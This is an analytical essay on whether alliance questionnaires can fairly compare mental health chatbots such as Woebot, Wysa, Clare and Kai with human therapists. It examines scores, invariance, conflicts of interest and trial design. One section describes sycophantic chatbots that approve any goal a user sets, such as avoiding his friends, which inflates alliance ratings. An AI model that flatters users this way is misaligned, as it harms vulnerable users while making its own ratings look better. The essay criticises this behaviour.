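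Only one of these studies randomised people between chatbots. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) gave 160 American adults either a generative or a rule-based version of Woebot for two weeks. It used only the four bond items.

Scores may depend on who asks the questions. When Woebot asks users whether it cares about them, some will answer politely, as they might if a therapist read the form aloud and wrote down their answers. Clare's users answered in a separate online survey, which avoids this problem.

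### What users answered

| Chatbot and study | People who answered | When | Subscales | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, Darcy and colleagues | 36,070 | Within 5 days | All | 3.36 (goal 3.25, task 2.99, bond 3.84) |
| Wysa, Beatty and colleagues | 1,205 | Within 5 days | All | 3.64 (goal 3.62, task 3.33, bond 3.98) |
| Wysa, repeat | 226 | 3 days later | All | 3.75 (goal 3.70, task 3.50, bond 4.05) |
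| Clare, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025 | 348 | Day 3 to 5 | All | 3.76 |
| Clare, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026 | 53 | Week 4 | All | 3.40 (goal 3.32, task 3.27, bond 3.60) |
| Clare, same study | 21 | Week 8 | All | 3.34 (goal 3.21, task 3.20, bond 3.61) |
| Generative Woebot, Campellone and colleagues | 81 randomised | Day 3; week 2 | Bond | 3.8; 3.9 |
| Rule-based Woebot, same trial | 79 randomised | Day 3; week 2 | Bond | 3.6; 3.9 |
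| Pat, Mostovoy and colleagues | 54 | Week 4 | All | 4.10 (goal 4.09, task 3.93, bond 4.03) |
| Pat, same study | 43 | Week 8 | All | 4.10 (goal 4.19, task 4.06, bond 3.92) |
| Pat, same study | 20 | Week 12 | All | 4.04 (goal 4.13, task 3.94, bond 4.06) |

Users of Woebot and Wysa rated the bond highest and the tasks lowest. Ratings varied even more between individual items. Mutual respect got the highest mean on both apps (4.20 for Woebot and 4.40 for Wysa), while the statement that the sessions had made it clearer how to change got the lowest (2.53 and 2.92). This is about what one would expect in the first five days, because a user can tell from the tone of a few messages whether a chatbot seems respectful but has hardly had time to find out whether its exercises help.

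Pat's lead over Woebot comes mostly from goals and tasks. At week 4 its bond score was 0.19 points higher, but its goal score was 0.84 higher and its task score 0.94 higher. Much of that difference is probably due to the human therapist, who assigned the parents modules to complete with Pat and discussed them at the next meeting. Mostovoy and colleagues caution that the ratings may reflect the therapist as well as the program. They also describe the alliance as stable over 12 weeks, but largely different parents answered at each point. Of the 88 parents, 59 answered only once and none answered more than twice.

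The Clare studies collected alliance scores after very little contact. Users needed only to complete an introductory call of about three to six minutes before being asked about their alliance. Even the 53 people who qualified for the four-week analysis averaged only 3.3 further calls of about 3.3 minutes each, or roughly 11 minutes on the phone in a month, along with about 24 messages. A client in weekly therapy would have spent more than three hours with a therapist by then.

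Surprisingly, the 53 people who stayed with Clare had started with a mean alliance score of 3.20, well below the full group's 3.76. This implies that those who dropped out of the analysis had averaged about 3.86. Some people may have stayed for the €15 paid for completing the survey, or those who bonded quickly may also have lost interest quickly. Among the 53, those who sent more messages tended to give lower alliance ratings.

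The rise from 3.20 to 3.40 by week 4 could be chance, because the interval for the change (−0.01 to 0.42) includes zero. Over the same month, average loneliness rose by about half a point on a scale from 3 to 9. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether Clare contributed to either change.

### A chatbot that understands against one that often doesn't

Campellone and colleagues' trial is the best test so far of whether generated replies improve the bond. It compared two versions of Woebot with the same small set of features, including an exercise for questioning negative thoughts and a gratitude journal. In the generative version, a language model wrote some of the replies, but filters checked all its inputs and outputs.

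When people described a problem, the generative version summarized it to their satisfaction 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based one. At the end of the trial, both versions scored 3.9 for bond. (The results table labels this measurement "Week 8", but the trial lasted two weeks.) If the bond depended much on being understood, the generative version should have scored higher.

A larger trial might have shown an advantage in bond scores for the generative version. With about 80 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.1, the difference in scores has a margin of error of roughly a third of a point either way, so a modest advantage remains possible, but the researchers did not design the trial to detect one.

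Expectations may have helped to even out the scores. In the generative group, 66% of participants correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the rule-based group. If people had to choose one or the other, about two-thirds of both groups believed they were talking to the generative version. The blinding was therefore good, and any tendency to rate a chatbot higher for being advanced would have affected both versions' scores equally.

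The trial ran in October 2023 with a language model that is now very old, and participants couldn't talk to the model freely. The results therefore don't predict how strongly people bond with a current general-purpose chatbot.

### The claim that scores match those of human therapists

Darcy and colleagues, who used "human-level bonds" in their title, compared Woebot's bond score of 3.84 with average scores from earlier studies of human therapy, which were 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT. They did not test the differences statistically. Beatty and colleagues compared Wysa's score of 3.98 with the same two averages, which came from samples of 88 and 26 people.

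The human figures are imprecise. The group CBT average comes from 26 people with a standard deviation of 0.80, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 4.1. Beatty and colleagues also cite two studies of depressed patients, one with a bond score of 3.6 in face-to-face therapy and one with 4.1 in a treatment that combined online and in-person CBT. Because the averages for treatment with a therapist range from 3.6 to 4.1, a chatbot's score is very likely to be comparable to at least one of them.

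Comparing only bond scores also favours the chatbots. On the full questionnaire, Woebot scored 3.36 and Wysa 3.64, while Jasper and colleagues' tinnitus study, the source of the 3.8 for group therapy, reports a mean of 4.20 at week 9. Mostovoy and colleagues put the full score for the individual CBT sample at about 3.8. If that figure and the bond score of 4.0 describe the same clients, those clients must have averaged about 3.7 on goals and tasks, compared with 3.1 for Woebot's users. On this evidence, Woebot came close to a human therapist on the bond but fell well short on goals and tasks.

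Darcy and colleagues might answer that the bond is more impressive because their users had known Woebot for at most five days, while the therapy clients had been in treatment for two to eight weeks. In the tinnitus study, the alliance took longer to develop in online treatment than in face-to-face groups, so an early score may understate what an online program can achieve. But first impressions of a new app can also wear off. Even among the 53 people who stayed with Clare, calls fell from 1.8 in the first week to 0.4 in the fourth. A score from day 5 can't show which effect is larger.

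These scores may also not represent the users who didn't answer. Of the 177,212 people eligible for the Woebot study, about 20% completed the questionnaires in time. If the other 80% had given an average bond score of 2.5, the average for everyone would have been about 2.8, not 3.84. Nobody knows how they would have answered, and the large sample doesn't help, because it makes the average more precise only for those who did. Beatty and colleagues invited 67,215 new users and analysed 1,205, or 1.8%, though they also excluded people with few symptoms.

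Therapy samples are selective too. Jasper and colleagues randomised 128 people but based their alliance results on the 64 who filled in the form all three times. Clients who dislike a therapist may well have dropped out by week 9, just as people who dislike an app may delete it on the second day. Therapy and app samples are biased in the same direction, but there is no reason to expect the biases to be equally large.

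A chatbot and a therapist can both score "high" even if the therapist scores much higher, so the label doesn't show that they are comparable. The Woebot, Wysa and Clare papers that report the full questionnaire all count scores above 3.45 as high, a boundary taken from Jasper and colleagues' tinnitus study. In that study, people in face-to-face groups had a mean score of 4.20 and people in guided online treatment had a mean of 3.59. Both means count as high, although they are nearly a full standard deviation apart.

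Many of the people making these comparisons worked for the companies concerned. The 2021 Woebot paper lists Woebot Health as the affiliation of all five authors, and the 2025 trial's fifteen authors all worked there at the time. Wysa employed two of its study's four authors. The 2025 Clare paper and the Pat paper also include company affiliations. The 2026 Clare paper lists only hospitals and states that the company had no access to the research data. These affiliations don't make the averages wrong, but they matter for choices such as which human studies to cite, which subscale to put in the title and how to describe a small change. Beatty and colleagues' abstract, for example, states that scores improved over time, a few lines after reporting no significant difference between the two measurements.

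### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would have to randomise people from the same population to a chatbot or a human therapist. Jasper and colleagues showed that this is feasible by randomising people between two forms of treatment and giving both groups the same questionnaire in weeks 2, 5 and 9. Someone independent of the company should collect the answers outside the app. The questionnaire should include all three subscales, and the report should state how many hours each group had spent in treatment and how many weeks had passed.

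Everyone assigned to a treatment should get the questionnaire, including those who quit. People who used a chatbot twice and deleted it can still report how often they felt it was working towards their goals. If a study leaves them out, it compares only the people who liked each treatment enough to stay, not the treatments themselves.

The researchers should also decide in advance how close two scores must be to count as comparable. Half the gap in the tinnitus study, or about 0.3 points, would be a reasonable margin. To show that two averages lie within a given margin, with the usual error rates and no true difference between them, each group needs about

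n = 17 × (SD / margin)²

people. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and a margin of 0.3, that is roughly 120 people per group. If a chatbot lost participants as fast as Clare did by week 4, the trial would have to start with about 800 in that group to end up with 120, and those 120 would still be a selected few. Following up the people who leave would therefore do more good than recruiting more.

An easier improvement is to have people who use both a chatbot and a therapist rate both. The parents in the Pat study met a human therapist in their groups, but Mostovoy and colleagues report alliance scores only for Pat. If the parents had answered the same 12 items about the therapist, the study could have compared each parent's two scores from the same week. Even then, a parent might understand "we respect each other" differently when rating the therapist than when rating Pat.

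## Whether an alliance questionnaire means the same when the therapist is a program

A therapy client and a chatbot user who both answer "very often" to a statement that they and their therapist respect each other get the same score, even if they mean different things. The client may be thinking of the day she admitted to a lie and her therapist didn't lecture her, while the chatbot user may only mean that the program is never rude.

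Comparing a chatbot's alliance score with a therapist's rests on several assumptions. The questionnaire's statements have to make sense when they describe a program. Answers have to form the same clusters among people rating a chatbot and people rating a therapist, and people with equally strong alliances have to give the same answers in both groups. The score also has to reflect more than satisfaction, ease of use or a habit of treating machines as people. Researchers have checked some of these assumptions for meditation apps and internet programs, but very few for chatbots.

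### How equal scores can hide unequal alliances

Statisticians describe each answer with a simple model:

item score = intercept + loading × alliance + error

Alliance here means the true strength of the relationship, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the alliance rises by one. The intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the alliance, so it is higher for statements that people find easy to agree with. Error is everything else, and it averages out over a large group.

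Suppose that therapy clients and chatbot users both have an average score of 3.6 and that the loading is 0.8 in both groups. The intercept is 1.2 for the clients but 1.6 for the chatbot users, perhaps because people readily call a program respectful. The clients' average alliance is then (3.6 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 3.0, and the chatbot users' is (3.6 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 2.5, which is 0.5 lower despite the identical scores.

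A difference in loadings can also mislead, and the bias can run against the chatbot:

| Group | Intercept | Loading | Average score | True alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy clients | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot users with a higher intercept | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot users with a lower loading | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Measurement invariance means that the loadings and intercepts are the same in both groups. Researchers usually test for it by checking that the items form the same clusters in each group (configural invariance), then forcing the loadings to be equal (metric invariance), and then the intercepts too (scalar invariance). They accept these restrictions if the model fits about as well with them as without them. Comparing the groups' averages requires scalar invariance.

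However, the test can detect a shift only if it affects some items more than others, so it could miss the one in the example above. If the intercept is 0.4 higher for chatbot users on all 12 items, each of their averages matches the therapy clients', and the data look exactly like those from two groups with equal alliances. The test would detect chatbot users rating mutual respect oddly high given their other answers, but not politeness that raised every answer by the same amount.

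Earlier scores suggest that any shift in meaning may be larger for some parts of the questionnaire than for others. Woebot's users rated the bond about 0.7 points above goals and tasks, while the gap among clients in individual CBT was about 0.3. Woebot could have been better at bonding than at planning, or statements about the bond could be easier to agree with when they describe a program, and averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

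### Statements that don't fit a program

A questionnaire statement that makes sense about a clinician can be strange when it is about a program. The Agnew Relationship Measure, another alliance questionnaire from human therapy, includes a statement that the clinician seems bored or impatient. Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, point out that most researchers adapt the questionnaire for internet treatment by replacing "clinician" with "program" or "app". People then have to judge whether a program seems bored with them. If they strongly disagree, they credit the program with patience, though it could hardly have been impatient. In their own study, Luo and colleagues kept only four of the 12 items, which experts and users had agreed were relevant to internet programs.

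The Working Alliance Inventory caused a similar problem in a Polish trial from 2022. Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, randomised 81 young adults with mild symptoms to a self-help book or to Fido, a chatbot that recognised distorted thoughts and questioned them. They translated the inventory's short revised form (WAI-SR) into Polish and reworded phrases that assumed a human therapist. They still judged the goal and task items less relevant, because Fido didn't set goals or tasks and users decided on them as they went along, so they also reported the bond score separately.

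Karkosz and colleagues based this judgement on Fido's design, not on a statistical test of the items, but the scores are consistent with it. Fido averaged 2.71 on the full questionnaire and 3.25 on the bond items, so the eight goal and task items must have averaged about 2.44. (The team had predicted a score of at least 4.) A user who seldom feels that she and Fido agree on goals may have a weak alliance, or she may have noticed correctly that Fido doesn't discuss goals. Leaving out the goal and task items raises Fido's score by half a point, but it also removes the parts of the alliance on which chatbots tend to do worst.

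### Questionnaires written for apps and chatbots

Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by writing new questionnaires. The Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) is a 25-item questionnaire for mental health apps that people use without a therapist. It covers the bond, partnership, confidence in the app, openness (whether users feel able to express themselves) and client initiative. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, consider it particularly promising because its developers removed unsuitable items and added new ones instead of just replacing "therapist" with "app".

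Schäfer and colleagues gave both the mARM and the WAI-SR to users of Clare. The 21 people who stayed for eight weeks averaged 4.96 out of 7 on the mARM, just under the 5 that the team counts as strong. Their WAI-SR average was also just under its cutoff. The group's results were similar on the two questionnaires, but averages don't show whether the same people scored high on both. The team waited until week 4 to use the mARM because it assumed that a relationship takes time to develop, though it had given people the WAI-SR within days.

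The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI, or DWAI-6), which Bernaerts and colleagues used with Belgian chatbot users, has two items for each of Bordin's three parts of the alliance. Its scores can't be compared across papers without checking the direction of the scale. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version on which 1 means "strongly agree", so a low score indicates a strong alliance. *Engagement With Meditation Apps* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite direction, so an average answer of 2 could mean either a strong alliance or hardly any, depending on the paper.

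In *Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)*, Tong, Lederman and colleagues (2025) started from people's experiences with apps and developed a 39-item scale covering five dimensions. In an earlier study, summarised in CORC's *Is it possible to form a digital therapeutic alliance*, the same team concluded that users build the alliance through accountability, openness to apps, emotional experiences and connections, and flexible interaction. Tong and colleagues explored whether the MM-DTA predicts later results and is distinct from measures of other things, but in their summary they claim only that it agrees with related measures.

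*Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance* presents the newest questionnaire, which comes from chatbot users. According to the paper's summary in the CHI 2026 map, on a website that reviews papers from a human-computer interaction conference, Xu, Lee and colleagues had 56 people use two CBT chatbots, Wysa and Youper, over four weeks. Their analysis produced two factors, affective support and goal-oriented assistance. Control over the conversation also contributed to the relationship, while trust and satisfaction looked more like results of good support than causes of it.

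| Questionnaire | Length | What it covers | Some of the people who have answered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mARM | 25 items | Bond, partnership, confidence, openness, client initiative | 21 users of Clare |
| D-WAI or DWAI-6 | 6 items | Goals, tasks, bond | 536 users of meditation apps; Belgian chatbot users |
| MM-DTA | 39 items | Five dimensions drawn from users' experiences | 542 users of mindfulness apps; 58 users of a mental health app over 30 days |
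| CHI 2026 questionnaire | Exploratory | Affective support, goal-oriented assistance | 56 users of Wysa and Youper |

These questionnaires fit programs better, but they make comparison with therapists harder because therapists' clients have answered different questions. The questionnaires also don't share a definition of alliance. In *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and knew of no standard concept of an alliance between a chatbot and its user. They proposed one that adds user engagement to goals, tasks and bond.

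Including engagement in the definition of alliance seems a mistake. Bernaerts and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often had somewhat higher alliance scores (a rank correlation of 0.26), which is informative only if the definition doesn't already include frequency of use. If it did, Tom's alliance would also count as better each time he stayed up later with his chatbot.

### Whether the answers form separate clusters

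Adams and colleagues gave the DWAI-6 to 536 users of meditation apps, mostly Headspace and Calm. Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 for the whole questionnaire, 0.77 for goals, 0.68 for the bond and only 0.40 for tasks.

Short subscales tend to have low alphas, so the comparison with the other subscales matters more than the figure itself. With two items, the formula for alpha reduces to

α = 2r / (1 + r)

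The two goal items must therefore correlate at about 0.62, the two bond items at 0.51 and the two task items at 0.25. An alpha of 0.85 for all six items requires an average correlation of about 0.49 across the 15 possible pairs. The 12 pairs that combine items from different subscales must then also average about 0.49. So two items from different subscales correlate, on average, about as strongly as two from the same subscale. These figures assume that answers to the items vary by similar amounts.

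In this sample, the DWAI-6 seems to measure general attitude to the app fairly well, but it measures goals, tasks and bond separately rather badly. Half of the participants used their app for about 40 minutes a month or less, so many may not have had much of an opinion about tasks. Answers about a chatbot that discusses exercises with its users could form clearer clusters.

Judgements of chatbots often merge into one overall impression. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, people read replies to therapy vignettes, some written by ChatGPT and some by therapists. They rated whether each reply showed understanding of the speaker (the item meant to measure alliance), was caring, suited a therapy setting, was relevant to people of different backgrounds, and was something a good therapist would say. All five ratings formed a single factor, with an alpha of 0.94. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and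 technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, users of a chatbot for relationship problems rated its therapeutic skills on 17 items, and all but one loaded on a single factor.

Neither of those analyses tested a full alliance questionnaire. The CHI 2026 study comes closer, and its two factors suggest that chatbot users separate warmth from practical help but don't distinguish goals from tasks. Some research on human therapy also favours two narrower factors over three, so this may not be specific to chatbots. However, 56 people is a small sample for a factor analysis, and the two chatbots, Wysa and Youper, were similar. Both accepted free text, wrote informally and had no memory of earlier conversations, so the study largely lacked the differences between chatbots that might have produced a third factor.

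### Tests of invariance

Luo and colleagues came closest to running the test that chatbot research needs. They randomised 145 highly educated adults with mild symptoms to three versions of a seven-week internet treatment. One group used the program alone, another also exchanged text messages with a clinician, and the third also exchanged video messages with one. Every week, all participants rated four statements about the program, including that it was supportive and that they felt friendly towards it.

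The four items passed the test of scalar invariance, which requires equal loadings and intercepts, in both the first week and the last. The fit was weaker in the last week, when an index of misfit was 0.10. The paper counts values below 0.08 as acceptable. The equality restrictions did not cause the poor fit, because the model without them fitted even worse, at 0.13.

All three groups rated the program, so the result supports comparing ratings of a program used with and without a clinician's help. It does not show whether ratings of a program can be compared with ratings of a clinician, and Luo and colleagues call for more research on that question. Each group had at most 57 people, too few to detect small differences in intercepts.

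Alliance with the program declined significantly only among people who received text messages. Luo and colleagues suggest that having a clinician may have led this group to expect more human connection than text messages could provide. If so, they may have held the same program to a higher standard, which could lower all four answers together. The test could not distinguish that from a weaker alliance.

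No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance between chatbot users and the clients of human therapists. In November 2026, Schäfer and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether the WAI-SR and the mARM capture equivalent processes with AI, and called for AI-specific validation. A lack of data can't fully explain the gap, because *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Working Alliance Inventory* tested a short form of the questionnaire on 690 Dutch people with human coaches, and more than 36,000 people completed the WAI-SR for the 2021 Woebot study. Researchers could start by pooling two datasets like these, provided the items and answer options matched.

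Comparisons between groups of chatbot users need measurement invariance too. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Black participants reported a stronger alliance than white participants. They may really have formed a stronger alliance, or the two groups may have used the answer scale differently.

### Alliance or satisfaction

In the Fido trial, alliance scores on the WAI-SR correlated strongly with measures of satisfaction: 0.77 with the program's acceptability, 0.71 with its perceived competence and 0.79 with feeling understood. Because only about 30 people answered, the true correlation with acceptability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.88.

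Noise in both questionnaires would also have lowered that correlation. If each had an alpha of 0.85, the correlation between the underlying traits would be about 0.77 / 0.85 = 0.91. With a correlation that high, the two questionnaires would be measuring nearly the same thing.

Some overlap between alliance and satisfaction is legitimate, because people who work well with a therapist will usually be satisfied, and feeling understood is part of a good alliance. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* also found that people who felt emotionally safe, validated and understood reported both a stronger alliance and greater acceptability. A useful alliance score would still have to distinguish alliance from satisfaction, for example by being low for a chatbot that people enjoy but don't do any work with.

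Reddit posts suggest that the bond may be easier to separate from satisfaction than goals or tasks are. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) classified posts about using AI for mental health by how strong the writer's bond with the AI was and whether the two seemed aligned on tasks and goals. It then measured how strongly each label was associated with the writer's attitude to using AI this way, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.93 for tasks and 0.79 for goals, but only 0.12 for the bond.

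A figure of 0.93 is suspiciously high, because a remark that ChatGPT's breathing exercise worked can count both as alignment on tasks and as a positive attitude. The low figure for the bond is more interesting, because posts that combined a strong bond with negative feelings about AI often described addiction or emotional dependence. A total alliance score adds the bond score to the goal and task scores, so it counts this kind of bond as equally favorable.

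The habit of treating machines as people could raise scores too. Cadena and colleagues cite research showing that humanlike looks, voices and behaviour lead people to attribute mental states to a machine. Schäfer and colleagues accept that their ratings may reflect this habit, expectations or satisfaction rather than a reciprocal partnership. Researchers could test this by measuring how readily people attribute feelings to cars or computers before they use a chatbot, then checking whether that predicts their alliance with it.

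Researchers could also ask people to rate their alliance with a book, which is a good control because it can't converse. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* mentions a trial in which the chatbot XiaoE received higher alliance ratings than an e-book. If people gave a self-help book 3.0 on the WAI-SR, most of a chatbot's 3.6 would not come from conversation. The Fido trial had a suitable book group, but only the chatbot users filled in the WAI-SR.

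### A program that always agrees

Cadena and colleagues object to giving alliance questionnaires to users of today's chatbots. They point out that a human alliance isn't always harmonious. Therapists sometimes have to challenge a client's beliefs or behaviour, and this can cause a rupture (a strain or breakdown in the alliance). The client might resent a question, stop doing the exercises or decide that the goal was wrong. If the client and therapist acknowledge the rupture and repair it, the client may learn something and the alliance may end up stronger.

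Ordinary disagreements also matter. *CARE* (2026), a paper on assessing the alliance with language models, describes how counsellors have to offer an alternative when a client finds a proposed task unmanageable or unsuitable. Cadena and colleagues argue that current chatbots are so sycophantic that little needs negotiation or repair.

Sycophancy can raise alliance scores directly. Suppose Tom tells his chatbot that he wants to stop answering his friends' calls because they tire him. A sycophantic chatbot accepts this goal and drafts a polite message to his friends. Tom can then truthfully report that he and the chatbot are working towards a goal they agreed on. If a therapist instead asked what he would miss, Tom might be annoyed and rate the alliance lower that week.

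One bond item is about whether the client feels cared for even when doing things the therapist disapproves of. The item is meaningful only if the therapist sometimes disapproves. A chatbot that approves of everything can get the top score even though the situation the item describes never arises.

Average scores would then favour the wrong behaviour. If Tom rated the therapist 3.8, 3.1 and 4.0 in three successive weeks, the therapist's average would be 3.6, while a chatbot that always agreed with him could score 3.8 every week. Only the dip and recovery would show that the therapist had upset him and then put things right. Most chatbot studies measure the alliance only once or twice, too seldom to detect this pattern.

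Cadena and colleagues propose a different name for the relationship with a program, the "digital therapeutic nexus", and divide it into three levels. At the informational level, a program lists symptoms or explains a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, where Cadena and colleagues expect the risk of dependence to be highest, it responds warmly to personal problems and asks follow-up questions, but avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it draws on the person's history, challenges them when that would help, watches for ruptures and repairs them.

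Under one proposal, researchers would first classify a chatbot by its dominant behaviour over several conversations, then use an alliance questionnaire only if the chatbot is at the transformational level. The proposal places all current systems below that level, where it calls the bond only "perceived alignment" and agreement on goals "goal mirroring".

They are right that if a chatbot would have accepted any goal, its acceptance is no evidence that Tom's goal is sensible. But they also hold that genuine agreement requires earlier challenge or disagreement, which is too strict. A woman who is afraid of spiders and a therapist who treats phobias may settle on a goal within five minutes, and their agreement is genuine if the therapist would have objected to a bad goal.

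The transformational level also requires a system that can do the full range of clinical work without human supervision. Trainee therapists work under supervision, and their clients still form alliances with them.

The claim that no current chatbot qualifies relies on rather old evidence. Cadena and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which raters found a chatbot's replies more empathetic than those of psychotherapists, who asked more clarifying questions and explored harmful patterns more. Their main source on sycophancy dates from 2023. Newer models may challenge users more, or do so when a developer instructs them to.

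Researchers can test this. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) gives simulated clients expectations about relationships that the counsellor can't see, each centred on goals, tasks or the bond. Real users would still have to tolerate being challenged, and Cadena and colleagues wonder whether they would accept it or leave. Companies that advertise their alliance scores have little reason to investigate.

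### The alliance as the client perceives it

Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that these instruments have always recorded the client's perception. Therapists and observers can fill in versions of the Working Alliance Inventory too, but the scores that chatbot studies cite come from clients. If a therapist is bored but hides it well, his client's ratings will be just as high, and nobody proposes lowering them. On this view, someone who feels that a chatbot is on her side has what the questionnaire measures, regardless of what happens inside the program.

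Users' accounts lend this some support. Xu and colleagues asked 26 university students to keep diaries while using Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each. Eighteen reported at least a light bond with one of the chatbots, and the others reported none. Whether they bonded depended on the chatbot's warmth, but also on whether the advice worked, whether the conversation felt private and whether they preferred to lead it or be led.

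The reply that the questionnaire measures the client's perception is a good answer to the objection that a program can't have an alliance because it feels nothing. It doesn't make chatbot scores comparable with therapist scores, because two groups can report their perceptions sincerely and still have different intercepts, meaning that they give different ratings at the same level of alliance. Clinicians also care about a client's perception largely because it tends to go with getting better, and researchers have to establish that link separately for chatbots.

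Agreement on goals also involves what the therapist does later. A therapist who has agreed with Tom that he should see his friends more will probably bring it up next week if he lets it drop. As used in the CHI 2026 study, Wysa and Youper couldn't have done this because they had no memory of earlier conversations. A user who believed that either chatbot shared a long-term goal with him would have been wrong, however highly he scored the item.

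In *Relationship-Centered Care*, Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026) want designers to stop simulating relationships and build programs that strengthen a patient's ties with therapists, caregivers, family and friends. Such a program might keep prompting a patient to call a friend, and the patient might well give it a lower bond score for doing so.

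## Whether a higher alliance score goes with getting better

Nobody can yet safely compare a chatbot's alliance score with a therapist's, but the score would still be useful if users who gave higher ratings also recovered more. In human therapy, this link is modest. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients and found an average correlation of about 0.28 between the alliance and the result of treatment. This means that about 8% of the variation in results (the square of the correlation) goes with the alliance. At that correlation, about 59 in every 100 clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average result, compared with 41 in every 100 of the others.

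Psychotherapy researchers have long disagreed about what causes this correlation. Bordin thought that a strong alliance makes therapy work. But the improvement may come first, as when a client who starts sleeping better in week two feels warmer towards the therapist in week three. Falkenström, Granström and Holmqvist tested whether early improvement explains the link, and reported their finding in the title of their 2014 paper, *Working alliance predicts psychotherapy outcome even while controlling for prior symptom improvement*. Personality could also explain the correlation, since someone who gets on easily with people may both like her therapist and have friends who help her recover.

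Users' personality is even harder to rule out as an explanation with chatbots. Some therapists form stronger alliances than others with similar clients, so researchers can check whether those therapists' clients also recover more. Everyone who uses a given chatbot talks to the same program, so differences between their scores come from the users, their circumstances and how their conversations happened to go.

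### The Kai trial

Kai is a generative chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. In 2025, Anat Shoshani and her colleagues randomised distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy or a waiting list. A clinical psychologist led each 90-minute session for a group of about 20 students.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues report the results in two 2026 papers. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* analysed 995 students and looked at the alliance. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* analysed 977 and looked at whether lonely or insecure students benefited more.

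The alliance paper and the loneliness paper almost certainly describe one trial. Both have the same eight authors, three groups, average student age (23.1) and start month (April 2025). Kai's advantage over the waiting list on the GAD-7 anxiety scale is 2.15 points in the alliance paper and 2.08 in the loneliness paper. The loneliness paper and HCPLive's report on the alliance paper both give average use of three days a week, with 61% of students still active at week 12. The loneliness paper doesn't cite the alliance paper or explain why it has 18 fewer students. A meta-analysis that included both papers would count nearly all of these students twice.

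Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to HCPLive, though the research assistant who randomised participants had no connection with the company. The loneliness paper calls the trial pre-registered, but it was registered on 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began.

Its average GAD-7 scores show where the anxiety result comes from:

| Group | Start | After 12 weeks | Change |
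|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Kai's advantage of about 2.1 points therefore consists of a 0.9-point improvement with Kai and a 1.2-point worsening in the other groups. In depression, Kai's advantage over the waiting list was 1.9 points, about half from improvement with Kai and half from worsening on the waiting list.

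The comparison is still fair, because if something made students in general more anxious, a group that held steady did benefit. Israel's war with Iran in June may well explain the rise in anxiety, since students who joined in early April would have finished just after it. But the average Kai user only went from 7.2 to 6.3, a much smaller change than the 3.7 points that Kuta and colleagues considered clinically important. Outperforming group therapy is also less impressive than it sounds, because group therapy did no better for anxiety than the waiting list.

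### Alliance and use among Kai's users

In the alliance paper, Shoshani and colleagues fitted a set of linked regression equations. Students who reported a stronger alliance used Kai more (β = 0.31) and improved more (β = −0.58, where minus means fewer symptoms). These coefficients are in standard deviations, so a student one standard deviation above average in alliance would typically be about 0.3 above average in use and nearly 0.6 better than average in symptoms. If −0.58 were an ordinary correlation, the alliance would account for a third of the variation in results, about four times as much as in human therapy.

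ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), a news summary, describes the link between alliance and symptoms as indirect, but the wording of the paper's abstract suggests a direct link. If the link ran entirely through use, a stronger alliance would go with more use, and more use with fewer symptoms. The coefficients for these two steps multiply, so the one between use and symptoms would have to be about −1.9, which is implausibly large, to produce −0.58 between alliance and symptoms. If −0.58 is instead the coefficient for use and symptoms, the indirect link between alliance and symptoms is only about −0.18.

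The trial's randomisation doesn't help with this question, because it determined which students got Kai, not how well they got on with it. The alliance result is therefore as open to other explanations as one from a survey. The timing of the ratings also matters, because students who rated the alliance after 12 weeks would already have known whether they felt better.

In the loneliness paper, Shoshani and colleagues compared the 51 loneliest students in the Kai group with the 71 least lonely, leaving out everyone in between. The lonely students wrote 2,490 words a week to Kai and the others 1,217. The corresponding times were 124 and 61 minutes. In both groups, the minutes equal the words divided by 20, so the times appear to be estimates from the word counts rather than independent evidence.

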